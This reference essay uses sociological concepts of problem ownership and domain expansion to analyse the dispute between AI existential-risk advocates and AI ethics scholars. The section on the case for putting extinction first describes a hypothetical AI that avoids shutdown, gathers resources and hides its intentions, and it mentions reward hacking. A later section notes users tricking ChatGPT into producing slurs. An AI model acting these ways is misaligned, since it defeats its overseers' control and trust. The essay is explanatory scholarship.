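# Problem Ownership and Domain Expansion in the Dispute over AI's Dangers

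## How sociologists explain who gets to define a problem

In the sociology of social problems, researchers study how people come to treat a condition as a problem. Two of their concepts are ownership and domain expansion. Ownership is recognised authority to define a public problem, its causes and its remedies. Joseph Gusfield developed the idea in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) while studying drinking and driving. Domain expansion, which Joel Best developed in *Threatened Children* (1990) while studying American fears about harm to children, means redefining an accepted problem to cover more cases.

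Both concepts bear on a long-running argument about artificial intelligence. Existential-risk advocates hold that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control, and that preventing this should come first. AI ethics scholars study the harms of AI systems to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Each group wants legislators, companies and funders to focus on the dangers it identifies. The argument is partly about facts, such as what AI systems will be able to do, but much of it is about who gets to define the problem. Sociologists had studied disputes of this kind for decades before the one about AI began.

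### Claims, and why constructionists set their truth aside

Best and Harris (2013) show in *Making Sense of Social Problems* that the natural definition of a social problem, a condition that harms a lot of people, is hard to apply. It doesn't specify how many people count as a lot. One per cent of Americans is about three million, and many things that Americans call social problems hurt fewer than that. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some groups think same-sex marriage undermines society and others think it stabilizes people's lives, so they would not agree that there was any harm to count.

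Social problems constructionism studies how people come to define a condition as a problem, and it leaves open how bad the condition is. On this view, a social problem exists once somebody notices a condition, finds it troubling and tells other people. The way they define the problem implies a remedy and a profession to provide it. For example, neighbours may look at the same drunk man in the street and disagree about what he needs. Those who see a sinner will recommend prayer, those who see a criminal will want him in jail, and those who see a sick man will want him in treatment.

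The founding text is *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), by the sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse. They define a claim as a demand that one party makes on another to do something about a "putative", or supposed, condition. Filing a lawsuit, calling a press conference and setting up a picket line all count. A claims-maker is a person or group that argues publicly in this way, and the audience is whoever the claims-maker needs to persuade, such as voters or members of a legislative committee. Calling a statement a claim implies neither belief nor disbelief in it, so the term applies to a government scientist's report as well as a crank's leaflet.

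The word "putative" annoyed people, but Spector and Kitsuse meant it seriously. As Joseph Schneider explains in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, they wanted sociologists to ask whether a claim was viable, meaning whether it could win and keep support, rather than whether it was valid. A claim can have either quality without the other. The claim that witches were harming their neighbours was entirely viable in Salem in the 1690s, while temperatures can rise for years before anybody makes a public issue of it.

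The rule also has a practical justification. Public concern about a condition often does not rise and fall with how bad the condition is. Best (2015), in *Beyond Case Studies*, gives the example of child molestation in the United States. Public alarm about it has come in waves separated by decades of quiet, though very similar crimes took place in the quiet decades. Something other than the crimes must explain the waves, and a researcher who assumes that people worry because things are bad will not look for it.

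Many sociologists dislike this constructionist approach. In a 2011 presidential address to the Society for the Study of Social Problems, A. Javier Treviño complained that theories of social problems had explained very well where problems come from but had failed miserably at helping anyone. Schneider answers that sociologists may hold whatever moral views they like, but if those views decide what counts as a social problem, the field has no subject matter beyond the politics of whoever is writing. That seems right, with the limitation that nobody can learn from a constructionist study whether a danger is real. Such a study can still treat claims equally, because the researcher asks the same questions about a claim that AI will end humanity as about a claim that AI systems discriminate, and gives neither credit for being true.

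### Who owned drunk driving

A fatal car crash at night has many causes: the driver had been drinking, the steering column was rigid, a concrete post stood a yard from the road, the bar had a big car park, and the last bus left at nine. Changing any one of these would have saved some of the people who died in such crashes. Yet Gusfield found that American law and safety research focused on the driver.

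*Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (Moore, 2017) summarises Gusfield's argument that researchers and officials had built drinking and driving into a "drama of individualism" whose villain was the "killer drunk". They traced crashes to the motorist's moral failings and paid much less attention to social institutions or the physical surroundings in which people drive. Gusfield saw this account as the result of political and ethical choices rather than a necessary conclusion from the facts about crashes.

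To describe the choices he used three linked concepts, which La Vie des idées (2009), a French review of ideas, treats as the core of his model. Ownership is about who has the authority to say what the problem is. Causal responsibility is about what brings the problem about. Political responsibility is about who has to do something. It is easy to assume that these go together, so that whoever causes a problem must fix it and whoever fixes it gets to define it. Gusfield's case shows them landing on different people:

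- The owners were the researchers and officials who had made alcohol the accepted explanation of crashes.
- Causal responsibility fell on the drinking driver, who had no say in the definition at all.
- Political responsibility fell on police, courts and legislators. In the early 1980s, as The New York Review of Books reported, state legislators introduced almost four hundred drunk-driving bills in a single year, with mandatory jail terms, stiffer fines and impounded cars among the remedies, and President Reagan said that the country must "get these killers off our roads".

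The car and drinks industries are missing from that list, and both had worked to stay off it. Gusfield noticed that some groups avoid any part in defining a problem because they risk having to pay for it. *Corporate practices and health*, an article on how companies affect public health, describes how car makers put off stricter regulation for decades by insisting that the problem was the driver, not the vehicle or the road. They did this over seat belts, airbags and speed limits as well as alcohol. Drinks companies avoid responsibility more subtly. *‘Nothing can be done until everything is done’*, a study of documents from the food, drink and gambling industries, found that they described young people's drinking as the product of complex interactions between family, friends, media and culture. The companies generally left themselves off the list of causes, while offering to be partners in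 the solution.

Gusfield accepted that alcohol contributes to accidents and that somebody should act on it. The reference article *Drinking and Driving* reports that the risk of a crash doubles at a blood alcohol level of 0.05, is ten times higher at 0.08 and is hundreds of times higher at 0.15, the typical level among drivers the police arrest. Gusfield's argument was about how one true cause gets selected over others. This makes it harder to dismiss than a denial of alcohol's role would have been, but it also limits what the argument can show. A critic could reply that the problem's owners picked the driver because drunk drivers were the biggest cause anyone could do something about, and a case study of one country cannot rule that out.

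Gusfield also found that judges usually treated drunk driving lightly, even though everybody agreed in public that it was a serious offence. So a group can own the definition of a problem and get it written into law in the sternest terms, yet see little happen as a result.

A group that owns a social problem can lose its authority over it. Protestant churches led the American campaign against drink up to Prohibition, but after its repeal in 1933 they gradually lost their authority on the subject, and doctors and researchers took their place. According to *Community Mobilization and the Framing of Alcohol-Related Problems*, the view of alcoholism as a disease became the dominant American account after the Second World War. It located the problem in biologically predisposed individuals and made treatment the main policy. By the 1970s, scientists were asking whether so many different problems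 belonged under the single heading of alcoholism. Best sees a similar turnover in the arbiters of social problems generally, from Protestant clergy at the start of the twentieth century to psychotherapists in the middle of it and economists and neuroscientists more recently. Audiences often defer to such a profession without following its reasoning, but they can stop deferring to it.

Newcomers can also take ownership of a problem, without necessarily redefining it. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in 1980, had no research tradition or official standing. Lerner, in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, counts the July 1984 federal law that set the drinking age at 21 as the group's greatest accomplishment. Annual drunk-driving deaths had fallen from 25,000 to 17,000 by 1985, but cars and roads were also getting safer, so the campaigners were not responsible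 for the whole decline. They changed the accepted explanation of the problem very little, as people still blamed the drunk driver, whom they now called a murderer.

### Widening a category that people already accept

In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and colleagues described the battered-child syndrome, a narrow medical category covering small children with broken bones and head injuries inflicted by their parents. Twelve years later Congress passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, whose definition included mental injury, sexual abuse and neglect as well as physical injury. Child advocates then pressed to widen it further. Best calls this kind of growth domain expansion, a problem's domain being the range of cases that its definition covers.

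Widening an established problem spares campaigners the work of getting people to notice a condition, persuading them that it is bad, and finding an agency willing to deal with it, all of which a separate campaign for a new problem would require. Everyone agrees that child abuse is terrible, and there are already laws against it and people whose job is to enforce them, so campaigners only have to argue that some further practice also harms children. Best asks why people who accept that child abuse is bad, and that X harms children, would not agree that X is child abuse. He says only that this is "probably" easier than starting afresh and offers no tally of campaigns to prove it, but his reasoning about persuasion is hard to fault.

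Domain expansion can also be deliberate. Advocates may begin with a definition that almost nobody could object to, win acceptance for it, and then extend it to cases they could not have included at the start. Opponents know this, so they often attack a modest proposal as the first step toward a broader one, and they are sometimes right.

Best's 2015 article discusses domain expansion alongside several other ways of connecting one problem to another. People easily confuse these.

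| Move | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Nothing about the category; a new case goes into it | Reporters describe an attack as the latest school shooting |
| Domain expansion | The category comes to cover more cases | Emotional cruelty comes to count as child abuse |
| Domain contraction | The category comes to cover fewer cases | Legislators stop treating possession of a little cannabis as a drug crime |
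| Frame extension, or piggybacking | A familiar way of understanding one problem carries over to a different problem | Campaigners call the bad treatment of older workers "discrimination", a word their audience knows from race |
| Frame dispute | People worried about the same problem disagree over its nature, causes or remedies | Some residents want police to deal with public drunkenness and others want doctors |

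Sociologists had barely studied domain contraction when Best wrote, even though it is useful to anyone who wants less regulation. For example, a company that would lose an open argument against child safety can still argue that its product has nothing to do with child safety.

The distinction between domain expansion and frame extension matters most for the argument about AI. Campaigners used frame extension when they applied the idea of discrimination to older workers. Age discrimination became a problem in its own right, and it could have its own statutes and experts. Domain expansion made emotional cruelty a form of child abuse, so the existing rules covered it and the people with authority over child abuse gained authority over it too. Domain expansion therefore tends to give a problem's existing owners more to control. They have reason to welcome new cases that suit them and to resist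 cases that would bring in rivals or require expertise they lack.

Frame disputes tend to break out when a campaign meets resistance and its usual account of the problem stops persuading people. Sometimes moderates who want reforms fall out with radicals who want a different society, but Best thinks the splits are often messier than that. The parties usually know each other already. When a new drug appears, for example, enforcement officials want their mandate to cover it, treatment advocates want it in their programmes, and critics of drug policy warn against repeating old mistakes. Best calls such a set of regular participants a social problems cluster. When a new case appears, several groups in the cluster usually already have a definition it could fit.

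### Why some expansions fail

An accepted category can be widened, but not without limit. The sociologist Valerie Jenness studied where one category stopped expanding. In *Managing Differences and Making Legislation* (1999), she traced the development of American federal hate crime law from 1985 to 1998, examining which groups of victims it came to cover and when.

Race, religion and ethnicity were central to the idea of hate crime from the beginning. Sexual orientation was harder to add, but the Hate Crime Statistics Act of 1990 included it, requiring the attorney general to collect figures on crimes that showed prejudice on any of the four grounds. Gay and lesbian organisations had been recording attacks on their members for years, and they brought the records to the hearings. They also argued that these attacks worked in the same way as racist ones, because the attacker chose a victim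 for belonging to a group and frightened the rest of the group.

The bill did not cover gender, even though women's organisations had documented violence against women extensively. Some supporters of the bill worried that such violence was so common that counting it would dominate the figures, and they pointed out that the government already collected statistics on rape. They also doubted that it resembled other hate crimes, because many women know the man who attacks them, whereas the standard picture of a hate crime was an attack by a stranger who could have chosen any other member of the victim's group. Congress added disability to the Act in 1994, four years after it had given disabled people civil rights protection in another law, but did not add gender until 2009.

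Advocates therefore need to be present with evidence when the category's boundaries are decided, and they need to show convincingly that the new cases resemble those it already covers. In the argument about swamping, the size of a harm counted against including it, although it ought to be a reason for inclusion, because the new cases threatened to change the category's purpose. A rare, dramatic harm may fit a category of emergencies better than one that happens to many people every day.

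In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that people debate problems in public arenas, such as legislatures, newspapers, courts and charitable foundations, and that each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A committee can hold only so many hearings in a session, and a newspaper has only so many pages. Individuals also have limited time, money and sympathy. Far more conditions could qualify as problems than the arenas can hold, so problems compete for places, as do rival definitions of each problem. Claims attract more attention when they are dramatic or new, and less as they are repeated. The people who run each arena also watch the others, so a problem that becomes prominent in the newspapers has a better chance of a hearing in the legislature.

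Best observes that attention to almost any issue fades, and that a recognised owner can slow the fading by introducing new slogans and initiatives that make an old problem look fresh. Limited public attention also helps explain why two groups that both want more caution about AI might treat each other as rivals, since one group's success may make it harder for the other to be heard. But limited attention does not prove that any particular pair of problems compete for it, since interest in one could instead lead people to the other. Experimenters have tested this for AI.

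### The claims that sociologists tend to miss

Most of the claims-makers discussed so far have been doctors, safety officials and well-organised campaigners. Christensen (2019), in *Look Away*, considers this focus typical of constructionist research and a serious weakness in it. He argues that constructionists mostly study "top-dogs", people with a fair amount of respect, privilege or power, even though they know well that the contest to define problems is unfair.

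He blames some assumptions that researchers hardly notice making. One is that claims-makers trust the authorities and want their endorsement, but a campaigner for gay rights in Iran would be unwise to take the matter to a government policymaker. Researchers also tend to assume that people are free to complain in public and will do so in words. They rely on newspapers, court records and legislative hearings because these are easy to search from an office, but such sources are full of respectable people. Somebody who protests through song or silence may not show up as a claims-maker at all. Later researchers then learn from these studies what a claim looks like, and keep finding claims of the same kind.

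Christensen relies mostly on a close reading of the field's main texts. He notes, for example, that one textbook chapter on solutions gives twelve pages to public policy and four to cultural change. He has not surveyed the hundreds of published case studies, so the strength of the bias remains uncertain. He calls the model incomplete but does not say it is wrong, and he recommends more fieldwork among people on the margins.

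The criticism applies to any study of existential-risk advocates and AI ethics scholars. Both groups publish and use the language of policy, which makes them top dogs by Christensen's standard, regardless of their budgets. Workers who label training data for low pay, or families who lose benefits because of automated decisions, will appear in such a study mostly because an expert has spoken for them. AI ethics scholars do this more often, given what they study, but it is still different from those people making claims themselves. Some critics of AI companies may also not want official recognition. Christensen points out that supporters can take an endorsement from a distrusted institution as a sign that their side has sold out. A harm may therefore be missing from a company's safety policy either because its advocates failed to get it included or because they never tried to.

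Spector and Kitsuse defined a group's power as its ability to get its demands met. Christensen also objects that this definition is circular, because if the only way to find out who has power is to see who won, power cannot explain why they won. Ownership can be used in the same circular way. Saying that a group's definition prevailed because the group owned the problem explains nothing if the only evidence of ownership is that the definition prevailed. Claims of ownership need separate evidence, such as who pays the researchers, who trains newcomers and whom officials call.

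### Three signs that a harm is in the category

It is fairly easy to tell whether a hate crime statute covers a type of victim, because the statute has a list, but there is no single list of catastrophic AI harms. This reference uses "catastrophe category" to mean the set of AI harms that laws, frontier safety frameworks and researchers who study catastrophic risk treat as catastrophic. Frontier safety frameworks are company documents that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them.

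To decide whether a harm is in that set, this reference applies a test of its own, the three signs of inclusion:

1. The harm is named there. Legislators or companies list it among catastrophic or severe risks, in so many words.
2. It triggers duties there. Because of the harm, somebody has to do something: test a model, report a result, add a safeguard or hold back a release.
3. Research on catastrophic risk works on it. People who study such risks spend time and money on this one.

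A harm belongs to the problem's domain if it shows all three signs and falls outside it if it shows none, but many harms will show only one or two. Legislators can mention a harm in a preamble without attaching any duty to it, roughly as the courts of Gusfield's day condemned drunk driving but gave light sentences. Researchers can study a danger for years before any law names it. Sexual orientation would have shown the first two signs in hate crime law from 1990, because Congress named it and required the attorney general to count the crimes. Gender would have shown neither, despite the existing research on violence against women.

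The three signs are based on what institutions do, so they have the bias Christensen describes. A group that wants nothing from governments or AI companies may be stronger than this test suggests. The signs also don't measure how serious a harm is. A grave and widespread harm, with good laws written specifically against it, can show none of them.

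## Existential-risk advocates and AI ethics scholars

Until 2023 the two groups worked mostly on separate problems, and even an informed outsider could mistake them for one. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, Aaronson admitted that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

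The research field of AI safety grew out of the worries of existential-risk advocates, but many of its researchers don't share those worries and simply want ordinary systems to work reliably. A count of safety papers is therefore not a reliable measure of where researchers stand in the dispute.

### The case for putting extinction first

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, published an essay on AI as a global risk in 2008. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to general readers with *Superintelligence* (2014).

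Häggström's argument has three premises. People could build a machine far better than they are at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. They may manage this fairly soon. Unless they take great care over the machine's goals, it may develop goals very different from theirs and put those ahead of human welfare. Anyone who accepts all three premises should worry about companies that keep building more capable systems without knowing how to set their goals.

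Two further ideas explain why odd goals would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. The paperclip machine would make more paperclips if nobody switched it off, if it controlled more resources, and if it hid its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, because the machine could understand human morality without caring about it. He grants that none of this has been proved mathematically.

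Existential-risk advocates attribute the danger to the difficulty of specifying goals, made worse by competition between developers, rather than to anyone's malice. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a stereotype of the safety camp in which geopolitics and economic rivalry put much of the future beyond any single developer's control. The proposed remedy was at first mostly technical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) turned the philosophers' worries into research topics, such as how to supervise a system that produces too much work for people to check, and how to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Defining the problem this way calls for people who understand machine learning, much as defining drunkenness as an illness calls for doctors.

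Many who took up the cause came from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources. Some are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter enormously because so many people may live then. On that view, human extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent all those lives. For years hardly anyone in the field called for slower AI development, but that began to change around 2022. Häggström thinks people had held back partly for fear of looking like Luddites.

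### The case built on documented harm

AI ethics has older roots in the study of how technology affects society, but it grew quickly once companies and public bodies began using AI systems and researchers could document the harm. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The following year, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending to measure medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

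Neither finding required a forecast, because the systems were already on sale or in use. Identifiable organisations had built and bought them, so a critic could say who ought to fix them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts the two camps' diagnoses. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers ask whose values the objective represented, and trace the failure to social arrangements whose existing inequalities the system reproduces and spreads. The remedies ethics researchers propose therefore include audits, regulation and a say for the people affected, as well as better software.

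In 2021 Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell applied this way of thinking to large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that such models string words together without reference to meaning, that training data scraped from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that larger models cause environmental harm to people who see few of the benefits. Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google. Gebru says Google fired her over the paper in December 2020, while the company said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. The affair made the paper famous, and Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

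By then each group had its own ways of recognising expertise. AI ethics scholars had two academic conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), both dating from 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to collect AI safety papers and found that the field had no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Safety researchers published instead through companies, institutes and online forums, so a scholar in either group could build a career without persuading anyone in the other.

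### Two public statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked four questions. Two were about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter thus used both present and future dangers to argue for the same pause, and it borrowed the authority of AI ethics scholars by citing the Stochastic Parrots paper.

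The four scholars refused to support the letter calling for an AI pause, which had cited their research. In their reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had made some of them first, such as watermarking, which helps people tell real images and text from synthetic ones. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals. According to *ethicists fire back at ai pause letter* (2023), they called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, such as exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media that supports existing power structures, and power concentrated in fewer hands. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms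 right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The two sides agreed on some measures but still could not support the same document. Much of their disagreement was over what Gusfield called causal responsibility. The letter had asked whether "we" should let machines flood the world with propaganda. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. This disagreement affects who should lead the response, because people who understand machines should be in charge if the machine is the danger, but a company's engineers are poor candidates if the danger is their employer.

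Some critics accepted the letter's topics but rejected its framing. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that misinformation, safety and effects on labour are real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

The second statement did not mention present harms. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had left Google that month to speak freely. Dylan Baker of DAIR told PopSci, in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the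 same*, that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded more calmly, accepting that advances in AI might have made extinction more likely but arguing that other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent. It also objected to the phrase "risk from AI", which suggests a rogue machine and leaves out people who misuse AI.

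Baker's charge of self-interest has some basis. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can draw regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. But a claim can suit somebody's interests and still be sincere or true, and Hinton no longer had an AI company to promote.

### Ranking one danger above another

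Existential-risk advocates now had to say in public how the danger they warned of compared with discrimination. In a televised debate that June, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI poses an existential threat. In August *Rolling Stone* quoted Hinton as saying that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humanity was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination were already happening and that people needed to confront them urgently.

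Häggström accuses Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres of maliciously cutting the last 14 words of that statement when they quoted it in 2024. In the full statement, Hinton ranks two problems and asks for action on both, but the shortened quotation makes him seem to dismiss one of them. He still ranks extinction first in the full version, so his call to act on both may not do much to reassure a scholar who has spent a career working on discrimination.

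Bristow and colleagues record existential-risk advocates' complaint that AI ethics scholars dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and offer insults such as "fearmongering" instead of rebuttals. Advocates also objected that critics who called language models "spicy autocorrect" did not ask what autonomous systems might be built on them, a complaint that looks stronger as models have improved. If the advocates are right about the danger, working only on present harms would not prevent a catastrophe. They also resented the suggestion that their concern was insincere, since some had suffered socially or professionally for raising it.

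Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he concluded that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics scholars and that safety researchers almost never object to the work ethicists do. He says he belongs mainly to the safety side, and Bristow and colleagues describe less courteous behaviour there, including dismissals of ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as mere arguments about status. One explanation for the imbalance is that a group whose cause already gets wide press coverage has little reason to ask others to be quiet. Häggström considers it an open empirical question whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms.

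### Attacks on where the other side's beliefs come from

In May 2023, after Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", as People of Color in Tech reported in *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). She and Torres coined the acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, they share an interest in using technology to transform humanity and its long-term future.

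Gebru and Torres gave the full argument in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, where they asked why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what a human mind can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, they trace the values behind the project to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and the second hoped to do so through new technology. Gebru and Torres recommend that developers give up on general intelligence and build systems with a well-defined scope, which engineers can test for safety in the ordinary way.

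On this account, the people who warn about superintelligence and the people racing to build it belong to one family. Torres argues that even those who now want a slowdown will join the race once they believe they have solved the problem of controlling AI. Häggström used to find this absurd and now finds it slightly less so. He notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and kept racing.

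The TESCREAL label is much too broad for some of the ways Gebru and Torres use it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether it tells us anything at all. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without being interested in transhumanism, and someone can adopt the argument about control without having heard of extropians. According to Bristow and colleagues, even critics of the bundle admit that they don't know how many AI developers accept its ideas. An argument also isn't wrong just because eugenicists made it first.

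But the paper is better read as an argument about authority than about probability. Audiences that take experts' reasoning on trust care what sort of people the experts are. If legislators come to see existential-risk advocates as the heirs of eugenicists, the advocates lose their authority even if nobody has refuted their arguments.

Häggström likewise looks for psychological reasons why AI ethics scholars dismiss existential risk, because he believes they have no strong arguments against it. He suggests that years of opening talks with a joke about the *Terminator* films may have persuaded them that the subject is silly, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and it is also the weakest, because AI ethics scholars have offered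 arguments. Bristow and colleagues list several: that advocates don't explain how AI would cause extinction, that they attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and that they draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. These objections may not convince everyone, but they call for answers more than for psychological explanations.

His last suggestion is more useful and is directed at his own side. Existential-risk advocates often appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future, which he thinks has needlessly put critics off and made the danger sound remote. If AI could kill everybody within years, it threatens people alive now, and people don't have to be longtermists to care about that.

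### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They then linked authors who had written a paper together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same category, which was 83.1%. From this they concluded that over four in five collaborations were between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

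Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by searching their papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety terms, from 0 (only ethics) to 1 (only safety), and anything in between is "mixed". Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers together. The network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, of whom 27% are purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed.

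Half of the field's regular authors work on both sides, so it does not look much like two separate camps. The headline figure of 83.1% homophily is also impossible under the study's own definitions. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their scores, so a joint paper by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. If only exclusive specialists counted, homophily would therefore be 100%, so the calculation must include the mixed majority. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within ethics. Those two figures combine to give exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one side or the other, which suggests that the calculation assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards.

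The 83.1% figure most likely means that people who lean one way mostly write with people who lean the same way. It is still well above the 50% or so expected if two equal groups chose co-authors at random. But some of the excess is automatic, since co-authors share the keywords of at least one paper. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random. Shuffling removes both this built-in resemblance and any real preference for like-minded co-authors, so the check can't separate the two.

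Their claim about bridges has a similar weakness. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to just 5% of papers, but the detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered the figure only to 86.4%. Almost any academic network depends on a few prolific people for its connections, and this one would do so nearly as much without the division between safety and ethics.

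In an appendix, Roytburg and Miller report that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps along chains of co-authors, fewer than the 21.5% they would expect by chance. They take this as confirmation of the schism. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this closely, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are a little closer to safety researchers than to one another.

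The division may still be real, since two people can write about similar topics and disagree bitterly about what matters, and a count of shared papers would not show that disagreement. Roytburg and Miller put "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization" on the safety keyword list and "misinformation" and "deepfakes" on the ethics list, though all four describe people doing harm with AI.

### Problems that both fields study

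Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics that researchers in the two fields write about. They collected all 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences up to July 2025, along with 1,780 safety papers drawn from an earlier review, 35 research organisations and individual researchers. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

Some topics appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered management by algorithm at work, data collected without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions, while safety papers covered outsiders tampering with a system's reward signals and systems that repeatedly improve themselves or collude with one another. Methods also differed. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do, and work on reducing bias is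 largely missing from the safety papers.

Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use, but they often want different things from the same work. An ethics researcher typically wants an explanation of a system's decision so that somebody can be held to account after a failure, while a safety researcher wants one in order to prevent the failure. In December 2022, users were tricking the newly released ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and drug recipes. The writer Scott Alexander argued then that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear that AI will kill them later have the same immediate problem, because the companies don't know how to control what they have built.

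The two sets of papers have also grown more alike in language over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to use language closer to that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

They distinguish four ways of handling the divide:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. At its best it exposes hidden assumptions, and at its worst it consists of personal attacks.
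- Disengagement means declining to discuss the disagreement at all, often in the name of getting on with technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing a conference or a committee while each side keeps to its own agenda.
- Critical bridging means setting out what the sides can't agree on and working together on what they can.

They favour critical bridging, and focus on shared problems because bringing communities or moral outlooks together would need a different kind of research. Their evidence shows that there are plenty of shared problems to work on, but it can't show that this work would reduce the hostility, since people may study the same problem and still fight over who should define it. They also concede that confrontation is sometimes better, when compromise would only make a company's poor conduct look respectable.

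### More than two camps

For their comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assumed that every paper belonged to one field or the other. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research, and so probably understated the overlap. Bristow and colleagues think the binary itself is a mistake. They accept that the quarrel stems from a real difference. Safety people generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build AI that nobody can control, while ethics people think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. But people also disagree about many other questions, such as whether companies should release powerful models openly, whether intelligence can be measured, and how far anyone can steer the course of a technology, and their answers come in combinations that fit neither stereotype. The quarrel doesn't divide neatly along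 left-right lines either.

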